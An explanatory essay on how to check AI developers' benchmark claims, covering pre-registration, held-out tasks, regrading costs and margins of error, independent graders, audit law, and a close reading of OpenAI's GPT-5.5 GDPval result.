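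If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. This could also help with redactions like those in METR's assessment of Anthropic. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but a second organisation would have checked it.

### Committing to an analysis plan

A plan for a GDPval test would state the model version, its settings, the number of samples, the competing models, how ties are counted and the main score. It would also commit the developer to publishing the result, whatever it is. Someone outside the company should hold a dated copy of the plan before any expert starts grading.

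Naming one version in advance prevents the developer from testing several and reporting only the one that happened to score highest. Deciding in advance how to count ties removes another choice that can change the score by a few points.

The best example from AI is CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model looked much weaker on tests chosen in advance than on those DeepSeek had reported. This is only one case, and the two sets of tests differed in more than when they were chosen.

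A developer can get around a plan by running a private trial first, then writing the plan to suit the result. The Cochrane review found more favourable results in sponsored studies but no difference in selective reporting of outcomes, so preventing selective reporting may leave much of the bias in place.

Plans also help readers decide how to act on the results. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to say which scores would count as evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they set those ranges before the test. A company buying AI for its accounts department could likewise decide, before seeing any scores, what win-or-tie rate would justify the purchase.

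### Holding items back

A held-out set is a safeguard only if the developer doesn't have it. OpenAI has GDPval's 1,100 unreleased tasks, so they provide no check on OpenAI. By contrast, an outside organisation holds the private projects in the Remote Labor Index.

An outside body can set tasks aside cheaply while it is building a benchmark, but adding them later is expensive because each new task needs a professional's deliverable. At GDPval's average of 9.5 hours per task and a rate of $90 an hour, 50 deliverables would cost about $43,000, excluding the cost of writing the requests and grading the models.

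Fifty tasks also provide a weak test. With GDPval's nine verdicts per task and the earlier assumptions about variance, the difference between a model's scores on 50 new tasks and on the 220 open ones would have a margin of error of about ±9 points. The new tasks might also be easier or harder than the open ones, as probably happened with FrontierMath's held-out problems.

Using the tasks can also expose them, because a tester who runs a model through the developer's own service sends the developer every request. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, commits developers that sign it not to store or analyse material from outside tests without the evaluators' "express permission". An evaluator would find it hard to verify that a developer had kept this promise, so a held-out task gives its strongest result the first time it is used.

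### Releasing outputs and regrading a tenth

If a developer releases the model's deliverables and the experts' verdicts, outsiders can check the grading without running the model. Suppose an outside body picks 198 of GDPval's 1,980 comparisons at random and has a new expert repeat each one without seeing the original verdict. This would cost about $18,000 if each comparison took an hour, or about $32,000 if each took 109 minutes, GDPval's average for a first review. The higher figure may be more realistic because the new graders would be reading most of the requests for the first time.

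To see what that money buys, compare the new score with the old one on the same 198 comparisons. If we ignore ties, GDPval's experts disagree about 29.2% of the time even when nobody is biased. Each disagreement moves the difference up or down by one comparison, so:

standard error = √(0.292/198) = 3.8 percentage points

The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or ±7.5 points. The last column of the table gives the smallest true discrepancy that the check has an 80% chance of detecting, about 2.8 standard errors.

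| Share regraded | Comparisons | Cost at 1 hour each | Cost at 109 minutes each | 95% margin | Discrepancy detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99 | $9,000 | $16,000 | ±10.6 | 15 points |
| 10% | 198 | $18,000 | $32,000 | ±7.5 | 11 points |
| 25% | 495 | $45,000 | $81,000 | ±4.8 | 7 points |
| 50% | 990 | $89,000 | $162,000 | ±3.4 | 5 points |
| 100% | 1,980 | $178,000 | $324,000 | ±2.4 | 3 points |

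Regrading a tenth of the graded responses would very probably catch an error as large as the 13-point gap between the score OpenAI's model grader gave GPT-5 and OpenAI's official score for it, but would miss a five-point bias about three times in four.

The check can be more precise at no extra cost. GDPval has three verdicts on each of a model's 660 deliverables. If the tester picks 198 different deliverables and compares each new verdict with the average of the three old ones, the margin falls to ±6.1 points and the smallest detectable discrepancy falls to about nine points.

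Checking the gap between two models takes twice as much grading as checking one model. With the simple method, the margin of error on the change in that gap would be ±10.6 points, which is more than Claude Opus 4.1's lead over GPT-5 in the original results.

The outside body must choose the sample, because a developer could pick the 198 comparisons least likely to be reversed. It should choose after the original verdicts are final. Honest experts often disagree, so a single reversed verdict proves nothing, and the tester should look for reversals that mostly favour one side.

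McCaslin and colleagues use the same fraction in a hypothetical example, in which three biologists regrade 192 of 1,920 answers to check a model grader. A tester could use the same new verdicts to check the original experts too.

Full public release would let other developers train on the deliverables and learn from the graders' comments what loses points. Giving the files to one outside body under a confidentiality agreement avoids most of this risk. The body should still be free to publish how many verdicts it checked and the size of any discrepancy.

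### Running the model again

Regrading can't reveal whether the developer used a special prompt, an unreleased version or a lucky set of runs, because the new experts see the same deliverables. In a replication, the tester gives the public model the requests from a sample of the open tasks, and new experts compare its work with the professionals' deliverables, which are already public.

A replication that collects one verdict on one new deliverable for each of 198 tasks would again cost about $18,000 in grading, plus computing. If the developer has published its result for each task, the difference between the two scores would have a margin of error of about ±6.7 points under the earlier assumptions. Replication therefore covers more of the ways a developer can influence a score than regrading does, at a similar cost.

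The weakness of a rerun is that a different score could have several causes. Epoch AI's rerun of o3 on FrontierMath did not establish which one explained the difference. A tester with access to the original deliverables can narrow down the cause by also having new experts regrade some of them. If those experts agree with the original grades but the rerun scores much lower, the difference probably comes from how the model was run.

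A fair replication needs the original settings, which developers often leave out, and it usually has to wait until the model is public. These problems may not matter to a buyer, who cares about the score an ordinary customer can get, even if the developer's higher score was accurate for its own setup.

### Letting a third party recruit the graders

A developer that recruits graders also decides whom to hire again. Graders may guess that generous verdicts will bring them more work, even if the developer never asks for them. If another organisation chooses, pays and rehires the graders, the developer has much less influence over them.

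The hourly rates can stay the same, but the recruiter will charge for its work. A 25% fee, for example, would add about $45,000 to GDPval's cost of $178,000 per model. Finding a suitable recruiter is harder. Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI have the experts, but AI developers are among their customers. A university or professional association would be more independent but would have to build a panel of experts for each occupation.

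The recruiter can also withhold the name of the developer that is paying from graders. It should still tell them that an AI company is involved, since FrontierMath's contributors objected to not knowing this.

McCaslin and colleagues warn that recruitment can bias an expert panel. For instance, people who train AI models full-time may judge an AI-written memo differently from lawyers who rarely see one. The evaluation report should therefore say where the recruiter found the experts, even when the developer had no part in choosing them.

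### Pooling the money and assigning the evaluator

Pollution control provides the strongest evidence that changing who hires and pays an evaluator can change the findings. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an outside audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a different system.

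The researchers changed four things for these plants:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the pollution readings, without warning the plants.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers'.

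Under the old system, auditors reported about 84% of readings as within the legal limit, while the engineers' measurements put the true figure at about 56%. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to get accurate reports.

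Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported higher pollution at plants in the new system than at plants that had hired them directly. This is good evidence that the arrangement affected what auditors reported, and that the experiment hadn't simply attracted more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues made the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. With rechecks alone, for example, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient so that plants would hire them again. The experiment therefore doesn't show that random assignment or a central pool would work by itself.

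AI evaluation has the same basic problem when a developer chooses the evaluator, pays it and receives its report. But the 80% reduction is a poor forecast for AI. Gujarat's auditors often charged less than the measurements cost, so some probably never took them. No published evidence suggests that GDPval's graders invented verdicts, so AI evaluation may have far less false reporting to remove.

A pollution reading is also easier to check than an expert's opinion. Suppose one nurse grades all 45 of a model's nursing comparisons and a colleague repeats 20% of them, which is nine. An honest nurse would agree with the colleague on six or seven on average, but anything from four to nine would be unsurprising. A nurse who tossed a coin would average four or five, so linking pay to nine rechecks would mostly reward luck. It might also encourage graders to guess what a colleague would say. Rechecks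 are more useful for finding a bias across the whole panel.

Gujarat's regulator could also force plants to take part, and it had disconnected utilities at about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. But nobody can currently make OpenAI accept a randomly assigned evaluator for GDPval. The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that an industry would agree to pay for one.

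Cost probably wouldn't be the main obstacle for large AI developers. Grading one model on GDPval and rechecking 20% of the verdicts would cost about $214,000. For a pool that tested 20 models a year, that comes to about $4.3 million, or about $710,000 for each of six developers. Agreeing on who runs the pool would be harder, and so would finding several competent and secure evaluators for it to assign. Developers would also have to agree not to withdraw when they expected a bad result.

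### What the law requires

The rules below cover severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over AI. None requires an outside check on a score for office work. Someone commissioning an evaluation could still use their wording in a contract.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers ensure that outside evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe enough or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act.

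The European Commission gives the most detailed definition of independence. An evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" (the developer) and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. The definition sets no threshold for how large a fee would create dependence. It also doesn't mention control over publication, so an evaluator might still qualify even if the developer could block its report.

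California's rule is much weaker. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing catastrophic risks. Its reporting provisions set no conditions for those evaluators' independence or pay. They also require a developer that redacts a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

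New York's RAISE Act uses the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version required independent audits, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that negotiators removed that requirement after months of talks strongly influenced by industry. The enacted law therefore has no rules on auditors' independence or pay like those in Illinois.

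Illinois went further in July 2026 with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's safety-framework requirements. Neither side may have a "financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay the auditor but may not "condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results". The auditor must also disclose any conflicts of interest among its staff. The audits don't begin until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

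These rules prevent a developer from paying extra for a good report, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. Gujarat's old system also had safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports, yet they still reported many violations as compliance. Illinois may enforce its rules better, but even if an auditor's pay can't depend on the results, the auditor still has a reason to please the client.

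DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft federal proposal under which the director of CAISI would license and oversee "independent verification organizations". Developers would still hire one of these organisations themselves (DLA Piper, 2026). Licensing could exclude incompetent or compromised auditors, but the licensed ones would still compete for developers' business.

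Members of the House introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It would include independent audits, with requirements that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that three senators were preparing a separate AI safety bill.

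A Massachusetts proposal would require developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organisations. More frequent evaluations would produce more current results, but evaluators would also have more future work to lose by displeasing the developer, unless someone else decided who got the next contract.

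## Reading a published result: GPT-5.5 on GDPval

No law requires an outside check on a score for office work, so readers usually have to judge such a score from what the developer publishes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) announced on 23 April 2026 that the new model had won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with human professionals on GDPval. It listed scores of 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the same day that GPT-5.5 had set a record.

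The published evidence falls well short of showing that AI can now do 85% of office work as well as a professional, or that OpenAI's model does it best.

### Who graded the work

OpenAI describes GDPval in one sentence and gives the scores. The text and footnotes don't include the graders' identities, the number of tasks, the number of comparisons or the margin of error.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), published four months earlier, disclosed more. It attributed GPT-5.2 Thinking's score of 70.9% to "expert human judges" and quoted one of them. It also separated wins from ties, reporting that the model won 49.8% of its comparisons outright and tied 21.1%. GPT-5.2 Pro led GPT-5.2 Thinking by 3.2 points on wins and ties combined, but by 10.2 points on outright wins.

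For GPT-5.5, OpenAI published only the combined rate of wins and ties. If ties were as common as for GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.5 beat the professionals outright about 64% of the time. If ties were as rare as for GPT-5, at 3.3%, it beat them about 82% of the time.

Experts probably graded GPT-5.5, though the public record doesn't confirm it. OpenAI kept the benchmark's name and metric, and it had said that its model grader couldn't fully replace experts. On a poster for the 2026 ICLR conference, Patwardhan and colleagues describe blinded expert grading and a top score of roughly 74%, which matches GPT-5.2 Pro's 74.1% from December. The scores in the 80s came later, without a similar description of the grading.

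OpenAI's April scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, 83.0% and 82.0%, are identical to those in *Introducing GPT‑5.4* from March, so OpenAI probably reused them instead of grading the models again. The experts who judged GPT-5.5 may therefore have been different from those who judged GPT-5.4. If the GPT-5.5 graders were slightly more generous, the improvement over GPT-5.4 would look larger than it was. OpenAI could check this by having them judge some of GPT-5.4's old deliverables.

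### Whether the lead is larger than the margin of error

With one verdict on each of the 220 open tasks, a score of 84.9% has a margin of about ±4.7 points. The margin on a difference between two models is usually wider. The table shows GPT-5.5's lead over each of four models and the margin on that lead under three possible designs. The last column uses the earlier assumptions about variance.

| Compared with | GPT-5.5's lead | One verdict per task, independent scores | One verdict per task, correlation of 0.5 | Nine verdicts per task, independent scores |
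|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.9 points | ±6.9 | ±4.9 | ±4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 2.6 | ±6.9 | ±4.9 | ±4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.6 | ±7.1 | ±5.0 | ±4.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.6 | ±7.8 | ±5.6 | ±4.6 |

GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini is too large to be chance under any of these designs, while its lead over GPT-5.4 is too small to rule out chance under any of them. Its lead over Claude is within the margin of error with one verdict per task and just outside it with nine. If OpenAI used all 1,320 tasks, the margin would be about ±2.9 points even with one verdict per task, and the lead over Claude would be fairly convincing. OpenAI did not report the number of comparisons, so readers can't tell whether its lead over Claude, its main competitor, could be chance.

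GPT-5.5 Pro's score is another reason to be cautious about small gaps. The Pro model costs six times as much as GPT-5.5 for the same amount of text, and OpenAI sells it for work that needs greater accuracy, yet it scored 2.6 points lower. GPT-5.4 Pro also scored slightly below GPT-5.4. The graders may really have preferred the standard versions, but noise could easily produce gaps of this size.

GDPval scores may also be close to the maximum that its grading allows. If experts pick the better of two deliverables about 82% of the time, as estimated earlier, a model whose work was always better than the professional's would win only about 82% of its comparisons. The real ceiling is probably higher, because ties count in the model's favour and experts make fewer mistakes when one deliverable is obviously better. Still, OpenAI's four models all scored between 82.0% and 84.9%, as one would expect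 if grading errors were hiding the differences between them. Some of GPT-5.5's losses may also be grading errors.

### Who ran the competitors' models

OpenAI doesn't say who ran Claude and Gemini on GDPval, or with which tools and instructions. Its general note covers only its own models, which it ran at their highest reasoning setting in a research environment that may differ slightly from ChatGPT. A footnote credits the results for another benchmark in the announcement, MCP Atlas, to Scale AI, but there is no such note for GDPval. OpenAI probably ran Claude and Gemini itself, as it did in 2025.

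Those details could matter as much as the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) mentions that the company ran GDPval with "custom skills" similar to those behind its previous results. A skill here is a reusable set of instructions for a kind of work, such as making a presentation. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used skills for GPT-5.5, or whether Claude had an equivalent. In the original GDPval study, a better prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by five points, which is more than GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7.

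Changes in setup also make OpenAI's progress harder to measure. In December, OpenAI noted that GPT-5.2 Thinking had new tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked, so the rise from GPT-5's 38.8% to GPT-5.2's 70.9% may partly reflect the tools. In March, it ran GPT-5.4 at a slightly higher reasoning setting than it had used for GPT-5.2. Better tools help a customer as much as a better model does, but only if the product includes them.

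OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement includes at least one unfavourable comparison. It shows Claude Opus 4.7 ahead of GPT-5.5 on FinanceAgent, a test of financial analysis, by 64.4% to 60.0%. GPT-5.5 led on OfficeQA Pro, another test of professional work, by 54.1% to 43.6%. OpenAI's own figures therefore give someone buying a model for a finance team a reason to try both.

### Whether anyone else found the same

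News reports of the 84.9% figure only repeat OpenAI's measurement. Epoch AI's GDPval page takes its numbers from the public GDPval leaderboard. The page's default chart shows wins without ties, so a reader could see a lower number there and mistake it for an independent result.

The nearest thing to a second measurement is GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' rerun of the 220 open tasks with AI judges. The archived *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* of 29 April 2026, six days after the launch, rated GPT-5.5 highest at 1,777 and Opus 4.7 at 1,753. A 24-point lead means that GPT-5.5 would win about 53% of matches against Opus 4.7. Artificial Analysis' 3 June ratings had margins of more than ±30 points, so this lead could be due to chance.

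GPT-5.5 kept first place for only a few weeks. By 3 June, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.8 had a rating of 1,890 and GPT-5.5 had 1,769. The 121-point gap is well outside the margin of error and means Opus 4.8 would win about two-thirds of their matches. Artificial Analysis then replaced its single AI judge with a panel of three. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) uses the new ratings, in which Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 106 points. Because Opus 4.8 still led under the new panel, its lead probably wasn't due to one judge's bias.

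The new ratings also support OpenAI's finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro was far behind GPT-5.5. Gemini had 962 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,494. Artificial Analysis gives all the models the same tools, so an unfair setup at OpenAI is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

None of this confirms that GPT-5.5 matches or beats professionals 84.9% of the time. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, Artificial Analysis set its June scale to put human experts' work at about 1,000 points. On that scale, GPT-5.5 would beat a professional about 94% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would do so about 45% of the time. OpenAI's figures were 84.9% and 67.3%, so the AI judges put GPT-5.5 higher and Gemini lower. OpenAI counts ties as full successes, while an Elo rating counts them as half. Adjusting for this narrows the difference for Gemini but widens it for GPT-5.5.

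Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, objected that the basis for the human reference point was unclear and that AI judges were doing the grading, according to Blockchain News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions*. The current version no longer uses that reference point.

A reader can reasonably believe that in April 2026 GPT-5.5 was among the best models at well-specified office tasks, and clearly better at them than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its lead over Opus 4.7 is unproven. Professionals probably judged its work at least as good as a colleague's in a large majority of cases, but readers have to trust OpenAI for the exact figure, and OpenAI hasn't described how the work was graded.

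### How one model can score 85% and 6%

On the Remote Labor Index, human graders accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects and 8.3% of Opus 4.8's. A poor setup is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's low score. The Center for AI Safety ran the model in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, on a computer with more than 30 professional applications. The model had up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one.

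The largest difference between GDPval and the Index is probably the kind of work they test. A model that had mastered office documents but couldn't operate design software would do very well on GDPval and fail most of the Index's multimedia projects.

File type affects scores even within GDPval. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. Under the same rules, it would have scored less than a third of its PowerPoint score on a benchmark made only of plain-text tasks. If file type matters that much among ordinary office formats, it could easily matter more for an animated film.

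Project length is a less convincing explanation. The Index's projects are longer on average, but the Center found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

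Many projects, such as the bathroom redesign, also have several parts, and one unusable part can make the whole project fail. But if GPT-5.5 had an independent 85% chance of success on each part, a project would need about 17 parts for the pass rate to fall to 6%. The model must be much worse at many of the individual parts than at GDPval's tasks.

Finally, the graders apply different standards. On GDPval, a deliverable with mistakes can beat the professional's. The GDPval judge whom OpenAI quoted in December said GPT-5.2's output looked like the work of a professional company, but that one deliverable had "some minor errors to correct". The Index's graders fail work that a client wouldn't accept, and they might be stricter because they know which deliverable the AI made.

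The two benchmarks' results are closer on progress than on the level of ability. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the score rose from 70.9% to 84.9% on GDPval and from 2.5% to 6.3% on the Index, so the ratio of successes to failures grew by a factor of about 2.3 on GDPval and 2.6 on the Index. The match is partly luck, because the Index's rise was only nine projects and the testers' software also improved. But we would expect similar factors if a similar improvement showed up on a test with mostly manageable tasks and on one with mostly very hard tasks.

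The benchmark that looks more like someone's own work is the better starting point for deciding what to delegate. If 80% of an agency's tasks resemble GDPval's and 20% resemble the Index's, the weighted score is about 69%. That figure would still cover only tasks with complete written instructions, and much of a real job is working out what the client wants.

### What OpenAI reported next

OpenAI stopped giving a win-or-tie rate in its next two major launches. The table shows how its reporting changed.

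| Launch | Model | Result OpenAI gave | Graders OpenAI named |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% wins or ties | Human experts |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 70.9% wins or ties | None |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% wins or ties | None |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% wins or ties | None |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,748 on GDPval-AA v2 | None, but GDPval-AA uses AI judges |
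| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | No GDPval or GDPval-AA result | Not applicable |

In July, OpenAI reported only the GDPval-AA rating, which comes from an outside body but compares models with each other. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 12 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a gap too small to show which model was better. The tables of professional work in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* instead include automation, computer-aided design and OpenAI's internal design and data science tasks.

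OpenAI may still have experts grade its models privately. It gives no reason in either announcement for leaving out the win-or-tie rate. It may have done so because a benchmark near its ceiling is less useful and expert grading is expensive, or because the rankings had become less favourable to OpenAI. On the GDPval-AA leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published in late November, none of the 15 highest entries was an OpenAI model. The top three, from Anthropic, Meta and Kimi, were within ten points of each other, with margins of error of about ±26. But OpenAI did publish some unfavourable results. Its September tables show Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra on Artificial Analysis' combined index, by 65.7 to 61.2.

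The Astra announcement also shows that better disclosure can be brief. For HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI explains in a footnote that it ran the Claude models itself, followed the intended procedure and used GPT-5.4 to grade the answers. A note of that length in April would have answered most of the questions about Opus 4.7's GDPval score. OpenAI also notes that it reports each score as the maximum at any reasoning setting. Picking the maximum can raise a score slightly by chance.

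### Questions to ask about any score

- Who judged the work, and could they tell which deliverables came from an AI?
- How many tasks were there, and how many verdicts on each?
- Is the gap between two models larger than the margin of error on their difference?
- How much of the score comes from ties?
- Who ran the competitors' models, and did they get equally good tools and instructions?
- Did the same people grade the old and new models?
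- Is a second source a new measurement, or a copy of the first?
- Could a perfect model score 100%, or would grading errors hold it back?
- Do the tasks resemble the work you need, and would you accept a deliverable that passed?
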